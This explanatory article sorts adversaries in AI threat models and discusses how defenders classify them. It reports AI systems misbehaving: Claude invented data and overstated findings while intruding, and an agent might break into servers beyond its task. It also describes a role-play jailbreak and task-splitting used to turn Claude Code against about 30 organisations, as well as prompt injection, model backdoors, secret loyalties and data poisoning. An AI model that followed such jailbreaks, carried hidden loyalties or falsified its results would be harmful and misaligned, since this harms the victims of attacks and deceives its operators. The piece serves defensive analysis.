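# Adversary categories in AI threat models, from states to AI systems that attack other AI systems

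## Threat actors and the five categories

A threat actor is a person, group, state or other entity that can cause or exploit a threat to a computer system. "Adversary" and "attacker" mean the same thing. A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, how, and what would follow if they succeeded. Generative AI models, which produce text, code, images or speech on request, have made it harder to identify who might attack. Attackers use these models in their work, the models are worth stealing or corrupting, and a few AI systems have carried out most of an attack on their own.

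One taxonomy for generative AI lists five categories of adversary: states, organised cybercriminals, hacktivists (people who disrupt or break into systems for a cause), autonomous AI attackers, and opportunists who buy jailbreaks as a service. The first three categories describe people with a purpose, the fourth describes software, and the fifth describes customers. Whether this mix matters depends on what defenders want to use the categories for.

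### Why defenders sort attackers

No organisation can defend itself against everyone, and categories help it decide which adversaries to focus on. If a hospital's security staff think a criminal gang is their most likely attacker, they can expect it to want money, to be unwilling to wait a year for it, and to move on to an easier hospital if this one is hard to attack. A foreign intelligence service seeking one particular patient's records differs in all three respects.

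The US standards agency NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates an adversary's capability, targeting and intent on separate five-level scales. Capability covers expertise, resources and opportunity. Targeting runs from an adversary with no particular victim in mind to one who persistently studies a single organisation, down to specific employees and suppliers. The intent scale also records how much the adversary worries about detection, which does not rise steadily with the damage intended. At the two lowest levels, the adversary takes or defaces things without worrying about detection. Concern peaks one level below the top, where the adversary wants a lasting presence inside the victim's systems and may be preparing for later attacks. At the top level, the adversary may aim to destroy a core function and cares about exposure only to the extent that it would interfere with its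 goals.

These assumptions guide security spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) pairs each kind of actor with the controls that matter most against it. State-sponsored groups get in through suppliers and stay for a long time, so supplier checks and hardened identity systems come first. The controls against ransomware crews include phishing-resistant logins, prompt patching of exposed services, and backups that nobody can alter. (A victim with intact backups has less reason to pay.) Hacktivists deface websites, leak documents and flood services with traffic, so defenders mostly need to keep the service running and leave little exposed.

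A small firm of no interest to intelligence services still has to plan for criminals. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that a profit-seeking attacker wants the largest total take across many victims, so automated attempts can be profitable even when very few succeed.

The choice of category also affects formal risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its scenarios from the actor, the target and the vector, which is the route of attack. The target determines the assumed strength of the defences, while the actor and vector determine the attacker's assumed intent. An analyst who picks the wrong actor will therefore tend to get the intent wrong too, and the error will carry through to the final risk estimate.

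It is easy to pick the wrong actor, because defenders have to predict the category before an attack and often can't confirm it afterwards. In NIST's example, a server outage may be caused by a deliberate attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) describes false-flag operations, in which a state might use a tool associated with criminals so that defenders blame criminals. Attribution, or establishing who was behind an attack, is slow and can fail. Adversaries also adapt to the defences they meet, which NIST calls threat shifting.

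### Guardrails, jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

Developers of commercial models try to make them refuse harmful requests by using guardrails, which include training, filters and usage rules. The guardrails a defender can apply depend on their access to the model, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks. A defender who can reach only the model's inputs and outputs can filter requests and answers. A defender who holds the model itself can also retrain it or monitor its internal state while it runs.

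A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. According to *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), the adversary tries to get a forbidden answer by making the request look acceptable to the model or to an outside filter. Jailbreak-as-a-service is the sale or rental of working jailbreaks, or of access to a model whose guardrails someone has already defeated.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. The content may be a web page, an email, a code repository or the output of another program. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, since some authors also use the term for a "direct" kind that the user types in. A threat model needs to separate jailbreaks, in which the user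 is the attacker, from injection through outside content, in which the user is usually the victim, and the wider usage blurs that difference. No known measure stops prompt injection completely, and Darapaneni and colleagues list several that only reduce it.

Attacks on agents can do more harm than attacks on chatbots. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. It chooses its actions while it runs, based on inputs its developer never saw, and it can hand work on to other agents. A hidden instruction that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may make an agent send off a file or pay a bill.

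### Tool, target and operator

Hayward and Maas's *Artificial intelligence and crime* (2021) divides the subject for criminologists into crimes with AI, where the AI is a tool; crimes against AI, where it is the target; and crimes by AI, where it is the operator, the party that carries out the attack.

Suppose a freight company runs an agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments. Then it pays a plausible invoice into a stranger's account.

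- **AI as tool.** A fraudster used a chatbot to write the invoice in the supplier's usual style. This is ordinary invoice fraud with better prose, and the remedy is a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details.
- **AI as target.** The invoice contained hidden text, which the company's agent treated as an instruction from its own accounts department. This is prompt injection. The remedy lies in the agent's permissions: it should not be able to move money on the strength of something it read in an email.
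- **AI as operator.** The fraudster had merely told an agent of his own to get money out of freight companies. That agent picked the firm, found the supplier's name, wrote the invoice and tried again when the first attempt failed. Investigators may find a man who has never heard of the company he robbed.

All three descriptions can be true of the same payment. If the fraudster's agent also wrote the hidden text, the case is an AI-versus-AI attack. An insurer, a police force and a software vendor could each correctly file the loss under a different heading.

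There is plenty of evidence that attackers use AI as a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems can help attackers at several steps, from choosing targets to developing ways to break in. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers mostly use language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malware and writing phishing messages, and rarely use them for novel attacks.

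AI as the operator of an attack is newer. In January 2026, *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), a paper for the United Nations crime research institute, still described crimes by autonomous systems as "anticipated". JadePuffer followed six months later. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* records it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely by itself.

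There is no sharp border between an AI tool and an AI operator. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a taxonomy published by the security company Sophos in 2026, describes three grades of AI involvement. In an AI-generated attack, the model produces an artefact, such as a fake website, and a human takes over. In an AI-augmented attack, the model contributes during the attack, for instance by cloning a voice on a call. In an AI-orchestrated attack, "AI is driving and the human is a passenger setting the destination". Most of Sophos's AI-orchestrated cases would fall under the fourth of the five categories, the autonomous AI attacker, which is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack itself, whether or not a human set the aim.

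### The five categories side by side

| Category | Motive | Resources | What deters them | Usual targets among AI systems | Control that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Geopolitical: espionage, influence, a foothold for later | Dedicated staff, long planning, bought tools where their own fall short | Exposure that would spoil the operation or carry a diplomatic price | Agents with access to confidential data; models and their suppliers | Supplier checks and hardened identity systems |
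| Organised cybercriminals | Money | Very uneven; the best groups have planning and support staff | Effort that costs more than the likely takings; arrest, where police can reach them | Agents that can pay, hold passwords or read customer records | Phishing-resistant login; human approval of payments by agents |
| Hacktivists | Ideology | Usually modest; widely available tools | Little, since many want publicity; an attack that nobody notices | Public chatbots and other visible services | Keeping services available and exposure small |
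| Autonomous AI attackers | Whatever the operator wants, or an aim that nobody intended | Computing power, model access and tools; no need for rest | Nothing known that works on the system itself; the operator may fear arrest or loss of access | Any system within reach, other agents included | Limits on what one's own agents may do; detection by behaviour |
| Opportunists who buy jailbreaks | Gain, curiosity or a grudge | Little skill; enough money for a subscription | Price, account bans, the chance of identification | The commercial model whose guardrails stand in their way | The provider's monitoring of accounts, on top of guardrails |

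The table's motives and resources for states, criminals and hacktivists come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and most of its controls come from Darapaneni and colleagues. The targets column has weaker support. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) sorts what attackers want from an agent into six objectives: stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, denying service, compromising the system and its tools, and bypassing content rules. It does not assign these objectives to actors, so the matches in the table are based on reasoning, not incident counts. Data theft plainly suits a spy, denial of service suits a hacktivist, and bypassing content rules is all that many opportunists need, but a criminal might have a use for any of the six.

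The deterrence column is the least certain. The Canadian agency gives deterrence as one reason attribution matters, which assumes there is somebody to identify who has something to lose. That assumption holds well enough for a government or a gang with assets, but poorly for an attacker who wants the credit, and it hardly makes sense for a piece of software.

The table's entries on resources describe typical cases and set no upper limit, so its categories stay distinct only if exceptions are rare. States without developed programmes can buy commercial attack tools, and some have working relationships with organised criminals. Criminals can use illegal markets to get tools they could not build themselves.

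### Other ways of sorting

There is no standard classification scheme. Maras points out that there are no common categories for AI crime worldwide and no common way of collecting data on it, so figures from different bodies can't be meaningfully combined. The schemes in use differ in both what they classify and how many categories they have.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) remains the current text: the agency lists the revision of September 2012 as final and shows no later one. It covers everything that might go wrong, attack or no attack, and has four types of threat source:

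- Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the victim's dependence on computers.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- Structural sources are failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, through ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected range.
- Environmental sources are natural or man-made disasters and the failure of outside infrastructure such as electricity.

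NIST classes states, criminals, hacktivists and opportunists all as "adversarial". It then divides that type by how the adversary is organised and its relationship to the victim: outsiders, several grades of insider, ad hoc and established groups, competitors, suppliers, partners, customers and nation-states. These headings don't include motive, which is considered later through the intent scale. A ransomware crew and a hacktivist collective can therefore both be classed as established groups and differ only in their scores.

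Autonomous AI attackers fit badly into NIST's threat categories. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, so an AI system that a criminal has pointed at a bank is part of the criminal's capability. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server in the course of an innocent task is harder to classify. No human intended the harm, no employee made a mistake, and the software may not have malfunctioned. The nearest heading is perhaps "structural", because its definition mentions conditions outside the expected range. But under NIST's method, assessors rate structural sources only by how widely their effects spread, which leaves out the agent's capability and targeting, the things the server's owner would most want to know about.

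The actor table by Darapaneni and colleagues comes closest to the five categories. It has rows for criminals, state-sponsored groups, insiders, hacktivists and "automated / AI-assisted" actors. A defender can infer behaviour from motive in the first four rows, but the motive in the last is listed as "Whatever the operator's is". That row is therefore defined only by its methods, which are phishing at scale, automated discovery of software flaws, and agents that chain tools together. It also covers much more than autonomous AI attackers, since a swindler who polishes his emails with a chatbot is "AI-assisted" too. The row is still arguably worth keeping, because defenders use categories to choose controls, and the controls listed for it, limiting the actions of one's own agents and detecting attacks by behaviour, differ from those in the other four rows.

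Sophos classifies threats rather than actors. It first divides them into malicious use of AI, which contains the three grades of autonomy, and malicious targeting of AI, which covers poisoned models, fake AI software, attacks that copy a model or extract its training data, and coding agents that install a compromised component while working. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) had already divided its tactics in much the same way. A single state group could fall into nearly every category, which Sophos would accept because the two halves call for different defences. Existing detection can partly handle malicious use, which is largely a problem of volume and speed, while policy and secure design do more against malicious targeting, which is a problem of trust and supply chains. Sophos adds that a headline figure for the growth of "AI-related incidents" is meaningless if it counts a machine-written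 phishing email together with a coding agent that let in a backdoor. It mentions attacks by agents on other agents only as a class that may need adding later.

Even catalogues of attack techniques only partly cover autonomous attackers. MITRE ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attacks both with and against AI according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), but Sophos finds that it covers attacks with AI only marginally. In June 2026, Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, the parent catalogue for ordinary intrusions, and found that it did not yet have entries for an AI system that directs an attack by itself.

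Researchers who study the models themselves often sort attackers by access and ignore identity. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes one adversary who can send many queries and learn from the answers, another who can influence the training data, and a third who can supply fine-tuning data or model updates. An intelligence officer and a teenager with the same account therefore count as the same adversary. This approach is useful because a defender knows who can send queries or alter data but seldom knows who wants to. It also leads directly to controls: limits on queries for the first adversary, records of where data came from for the second, and safety tests after every update for the third. However, it doesn't account for how patient attackers are or whether they can be deterred, and it doesn't help a small firm judge whether anyone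 is likely to attack it.

### What the five leave out

Insiders are the most obvious gap. NIST, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and Darapaneni and colleagues all include them because employees already have access that outsiders would have to break in to get. At an AI developer, that could mean access to training data or to the model's parameters. The omission is partly excusable because "insider" describes a position, and, as the Canadian agency notes, a person in that position may also belong to any of the other types. An employee paid by a foreign state is one example.

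None of the five rows describes competitors who copy models, although NIST names competitors among its adversarial organisations. A rival can copy a model without breaking in, by sending it a great many queries and training an imitation on the answers. The developer then loses much of the advantage it paid for. The motive is commercial, the resources may be those of a large company, and the traffic can look like normal use unless somebody measures the pattern over time. A state might do the same thing for its own industry, but a threat model that covers only states would leave out companies.

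The five categories also leave out people who mean no harm, which is natural for a list of adversaries. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) includes them, since the actor in its threat model may be a scammer or an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident.

These gaps arise because the list divides attackers by three principles at once. States, criminals and hacktivists differ mainly in motive. Opportunists differ from ordinary petty criminals in their means of access, since they buy what they cannot make. Autonomous AI attackers differ from all the others in what they are. Dividing attackers consistently by motive would have added a row for commercial rivals, and dividing them by means of access would have added one for insiders. Mixing the principles also makes the rows overlap. A state that rents a jailbroken model and lets it run an intrusion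 belongs in three rows, so the table gives three different accounts of what would deter it and three candidates for the most important control. How much harm this does depends on how often real attacks fit more than one row.

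## States and hacktivists

States and hacktivists both attack for political reasons, so these two of the five categories are easy to confuse. A state attacker is a government body, or a group that takes its direction from one. A hacktivist acts for a cause and answers to no government. States usually have far more money and staff, but direction settles the category: a poorly funded intelligence service is still a state attacker, and a rich activist is still a hacktivist. (North Korean units that steal to raise revenue take orders from a state and behave like a criminal gang.)

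Defenders can rarely observe direction. They see an attack and infer from its patience, cost and caution whether a government stands behind it.

### The marks of a state attacker

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, credits states with large budgets, teams that can sustain operations against well-defended targets, and stocks of zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about). States also have reasons to hold back. A state caught attacking American companies damages its diplomatic relations and risks retaliation. Zero-days are scarce even for states, so an intelligence service may refuse to use one on a minor target.

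A Russian espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) fits this description closely. The company calls the attacker GTG-20006 and considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its methods would be of little use to an attacker who needed money quickly. To reach some people, the group first broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then targeted the guests' devices. When it copied WhatsApp conversations, it suppressed the read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice. It also spent several days reverse-engineering the software of a single drone vision system.

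The group also used AI to avoid detection. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware, and rebuilt the malware whenever they had. Spies used to need someone to write a new tool each time defenders learned to detect an old one. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden onto the defenders, though it adds that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

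### The GTG-1002 campaign

In an earlier campaign, attackers used an AI system to carry out most of the intrusion work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

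The operators chose the targets and built scaffolding around Claude Code, a programming agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. The scaffolding split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of the agent, so each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which amounts to a jailbreak by role-play. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Humans stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen passwords and decide what data to take.

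Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it doesn't explain what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the human five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is roughly 3 to 5 per cent, well below the 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort" that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Perhaps the higher figure includes choosing targets and setting up the campaign. None of these percentages measures how much the human decisions mattered, and humans still made the decisions that made this espionage, including whom to attack, whether to go in, and what to steal.

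Claude made mistakes that a human intruder would be unlikely to make. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them. In 2025, Anthropic described these mistakes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By September 2026, the company was describing operations in which agents attacked several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision.

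The role-play worked long enough for the group to start the intrusions, but the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

GTG-1002 ran its espionage through the servers of an American company that monitors its users and publishes what it finds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states fear attribution. Perhaps the group expected its cover story to work, or judged that Claude's abilities were worth the risk of exposure. It may also have cared less about exposure than states are assumed to. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to the targets' systems to other teams for longer operations, so it may have kept some of what it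 gained even after losing the Claude accounts.

It is fair to question how far to trust the account, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company. Anthropic's 2025 report names no victims, gives no grounds for the attribution to China, and lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. Its September 2026 report does list indicators for several other groups. Anthropic also sells Claude, the product in question, and the 2025 report ends by arguing that Claude is crucial for defence.

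The speed of the requests shows automation, but Anthropic also treats it as proof that the AI was working without step-by-step human direction. An ordinary script can send several requests per second, so speed alone cannot prove this. Better evidence is that Claude took in large amounts of stolen data and wrote comparatively little, which suggests that it was analysing the data rather than explaining it to a person.

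The law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a wider objection to Anthropic's threat research, which is that the company sees only misuse of its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid its monitoring. GTG-1002 may therefore represent only the states that were willing to use a monitored model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave the group the maximum score on Anthropic's risk scale, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk attackers. The study uses the company's own data, so it adds detail to the original account but does not check it independently.

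### Why states want the models themselves

A government that steals a model's weights, its learned parameters, gets the product of an expensive training run. It can train the model further to remove the guardrails and use it where the developer can't monitor it.

An army with its own copy of a leading model would avoid the risk of sending sensitive data to a foreign company. Anthropic found in 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had been silently passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person to what looked like a Chinese model, but the data went to Anthropic, an American company.

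The other way to get a model is distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. Because Anthropic attributes the campaigns to companies, they count as the work of commercial rivals unless someone shows that a state directed them.

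The Russian group GTG-20006 came closer to state theft of AI technology. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers. Anthropic noted the group's particular interest in software for drone control and AI vision. The vision system was a specialised product with an immediate military use, not a general-purpose model like Claude.

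### Backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker can also change how a model behaves without stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage if the change makes the model perform worse, and subversion if it makes the model serve the attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A model may have a consistent political bias, which testers can find by asking it enough political questions. It may contain a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a trigger makes it do something harmful. For example, a coding agent might write subtly flawed software whenever it recognises a US government project. Or the model may have a secret loyalty, in which case it works for the attacker across many situations without any trigger and plans how to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors already feasible. When they wrote, they judged that models lacked the awareness and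 independence needed for a secret loyalty, but they thought this might change soon.

Attackers would most likely carry out either kind of tampering through the training data. An outsider can put material on public websites and hope that a developer collects it, but cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. An insider can tamper with the smaller, mostly private datasets used late in training, where tampering may be more likely to succeed.

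Banerjee and Aarne argue that states are the attackers most likely to try to corrupt an AI model. Intelligence services now have to find or plant flaws in one system after another. In the paper's opening scenario, a few coding agents write most of a rival country's software, so corrupting a single model could give them access to all of it. States also have the money and staff for such an operation, and they have sabotaged important technology before. Banerjee and Aarne cite the malware Stuxnet, which targeted a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems.

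They rate other attackers as lesser threats. Terrorist groups have the motive but lack the skill for anything beyond crude attempts, and employees who have access face prosecution. Criminals can make more money from ransomware or theft. AI systems with aims of their own were probably not yet capable enough.

The argument from resources makes a good case that states are the most likely to succeed at the most dangerous kind of tampering, but a weaker case that they are the most likely to attempt tampering at all. To show that such attacks already happen, Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who worked alone and planted text in public code repositories that gave users a way past the guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models ranging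 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hacktivist could produce that many. A state's budget starts to matter when the backdoor has to get past the developer's tests, activate only against chosen victims and stay hidden for months.

Past sabotage by states is an imperfect guide to the threat against AI models. Stuxnet and Triton show that states will sabotage machinery, but neither involved a model's training data. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne call state sabotage of AI models unlikely for now, partly because AI is "not yet instrumental to weapons development". Russian interest in drone vision software suggests this reason won't hold for long.

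Fear of attribution should deter a state from poisoning training data, though perhaps less than it deters other attacks. Poisoned data leaves no obvious sign in the finished model of who planted it, so the attacker may expect to stay anonymous. But if someone found a backdoor that made military drones spare one country's vehicles, that country would be the obvious suspect. The damage might also spread back to the attacker's own country. If Chinese laboratories train their models on Claude's answers, a Chinese agency that corrupted Claude could pass some of the corruption on to Chinese models.

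The ranking depends on how one counts insiders, since a state's best route into private training data may be an employee it has recruited. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, and who may want a model loyal to them. Their likelihood estimates are judgements about motive and ability, not based on counts of incidents. A developer can act without settling the ranking, because audits of training data, limits on internal access and monitoring of the deployed model help against both foreign intelligence services and disloyal executives.

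### A hacktivist with stolen AI access

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic classifies this attacker, GTG-50029, as a hacktivist. It counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14.

The attacker ran the campaign for a month on API keys (credentials that give software access to a paid model) that other customers had accidentally exposed. The attacker therefore paid for none of the AI, and the traffic blended in with that of the keys' legitimate owners. Agents did the reconnaissance and reviewed code. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked against at least four sites. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing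 political campaigns, including some that contained people's political opinions.

The attacker used the data as hacktivists typically do, combining it with tens of millions of rows from other breaches and publishing search services on the dark web where visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. The earlier stages looked more like espionage. The attacker hid among legitimate users and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

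The usual advice to leave little exposed would have helped here. But a party that had prepared mainly for attacks meant to take its website offline would have poorly protected its members' and donors' records, which this attacker wanted.

This one campaign can't show how many hacktivists use AI. Anthropic says that it selected the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Hacktivists' use of AI might be under-reported, because they advertise what they have leaked or knocked offline and have less reason to advertise their tools. Providers also see only what happens on their own services, where a person using stolen keys looks like a customer, and they can't see someone running an open-weight model at home. Some hacktivists, however, have little need for a language model, since flooding a website with traffic doesn't require one.

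Hacktivist attacks on AI systems would be harder still to count. GTG-50029 stole access to AI to attack political organisations, and showed no sign of opposing AI itself. An activist who did oppose AI could jailbreak a company's public chatbot and post an embarrassing answer. The company might well record that as a prank or a product failure, because nothing would show that the user was an activist.

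### State fronts

A state that fears attribution can pose as a hacktivist group. Hacktivists make good cover because people expect them to have their own political grievances and to claim credit publicly.

Handala Hack Team presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. Its best-known attack, on 11 March 2026, hit the American medical technology company Stryker and, according to SecurityWeek, wiped thousands of systems. Eight days later, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains, which it said Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used for hacking tied to psychological operations. According to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026), the department described Handala as one of several public personas of a hacking unit under the ministry.

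Exposure did little to stop Handala, whose website was running again a day after the seizure. In June, Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) judged that the ministry had probably added personas devoted to physical threats, and described the wider effort as retaliation during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. A government already at war has less to fear from being identified, so state attackers may drop their usual restraint during a war, when defenders most need it.

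A hacktivist disguise hides the attacker's resources as well as its identity from a company like Stryker. A security team that believed Handala was a hacktivist group would have expected defaced web pages and leaked documents. It is safer to assume that such a group has a state's resources until there is good evidence otherwise. Attribution can also matter financially, because some cyber insurance policies exclude state-backed attacks.

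Russia provides a second example. CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, or CARR, claimed credit for hundreds of attacks around the world. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges, alleging that Russian military intelligence had founded, funded and directed the group. Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* summarises the American view that the group's purpose was to deter anti-Russian rhetoric in a way nobody could trace to the state.

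The same announcement described another group, NoName057(16), more loosely, as a "state-sanctioned project" run in part by an organisation that the Russian president had established in 2018, according to Washington Examiner's *Justice Department indicts Ukrainian national accused of Russia-backed cyberattacks* (2025). State direction evidently comes in degrees, and a volunteer may join such a group out of conviction without knowing who controls it. These are also accusations, and the defendant, Victoria Dubranova, pleaded not guilty in both cases, according to a copy of the announcement from a Maryland state agency, MCAC's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking*. That title calls the groups both state-sponsored and criminal, while Lawfare calls them "hacktivists", so three of the five labels have been applied to them.

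### Fake researchers and journalists

Covert operators can also pose as groups other than activists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had banned Russia-based ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the institute used real researchers' names and misattributed academic work.

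In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two more operations. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had an invented leader named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did their research in good faith and wrote much of what it published, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators behind it used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording about an imminent water cut-off in La Paz, and the government issued a denial. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact 5 on a six-point scale, where few campaigns score above 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think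 tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to any Russian government body, but reported that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic, which investigated a separate campaign in the Central African Republic, cites an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023. Together, these findings suggest a state connection. But the link between the operators and Politology rests heavily on the operators' questions, and a contractor or competitor might have asked the same ones.

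The Iranian operation is even harder to classify. It used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, and OpenAI rated it 4. OpenAI thought it resembled a commercial firm's campaign for hire but did not identify a client. Anthropic points out that hiring a firm gives the client deniability, and it has found firms that work this way. One French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its politics to suit each client. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed that network. Headlines said "Iran" and "Russia" had used ChatGPT in the October cases, but OpenAI did not go that far in its own attribution.

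Using AI made these operations easier to understand. The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which persuaded OpenAI that the operators were running the research centre and not just observing it. Anthropic traced three other influence campaigns to named Iranian state institutions, partly because users mentioned their employers in conversation and left official footers in their documents. An AI provider can see the office work behind a front, where evidence of state direction is most likely to appear. It cannot see this work if the state runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

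Some political attackers are neither states nor hacktivists. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. Like a hacktivist, the operator had a political cause and no known state backing, but the operator lied to voters instead of breaking into anything.

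## Organised cybercriminals

Organised cybercriminals attack computer systems for money and divide the work among specialists. Developers write the malicious software. Access brokers break into networks or steal passwords, then sell the access to others. Affiliates carry out the attacks, often with rented software, and pay the developer a fee or a share of the proceeds. Launderers turn the proceeds into money the others can spend. They deal with each other mostly as suppliers and customers, so a gang can easily replace an affiliate who goes to prison.

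### A market of specialists

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a developer in Britain, GTG-5004, who was selling ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on criminal forums by January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The developer apparently could not write or repair the encryption without Claude's help. Ransomware affiliates have long bought skills they lack, and this developer was doing the same. Anthropic judged the software capable but gave no sales figures, so the case is better evidence of what one person could make than of how much damage it did.

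TeamPCP supplies other criminal groups with access to victims' systems. In March 2026 it tampered with several code repositories, including those of LiteLLM, a library that companies use to connect their software to AI providers. The tampered code stole passwords and keys from the systems of developers who used it. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), TeamPCP then partnered with ransomware groups, which used the stolen credentials.

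Some cybercriminals specialise in fraud. One member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to sort data from infected computers into profiles of the victims' habits. Another criminal ran a shop for stolen payment cards that checked its stock against three validation services and switched between them when one failed. Anthropic also found people using AI to supply false identities and to run a romance-scam bot.

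### Why profit makes criminals predictable

Organised cybercriminals have little reason to continue an attack once it costs more than it is likely to bring in. This makes them the most predictable of the five categories, because a defender can estimate an attack's costs and proceeds without knowing who the attacker is.

The profit motive affects how criminals use a zero-day, which a state might hold back for years. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Help Net Security that extortion makes it harder for criminals to use a zero-day for long, so their best option is to deploy it quickly. An extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, and a victim who knows about the break-in will start looking for the vulnerability.

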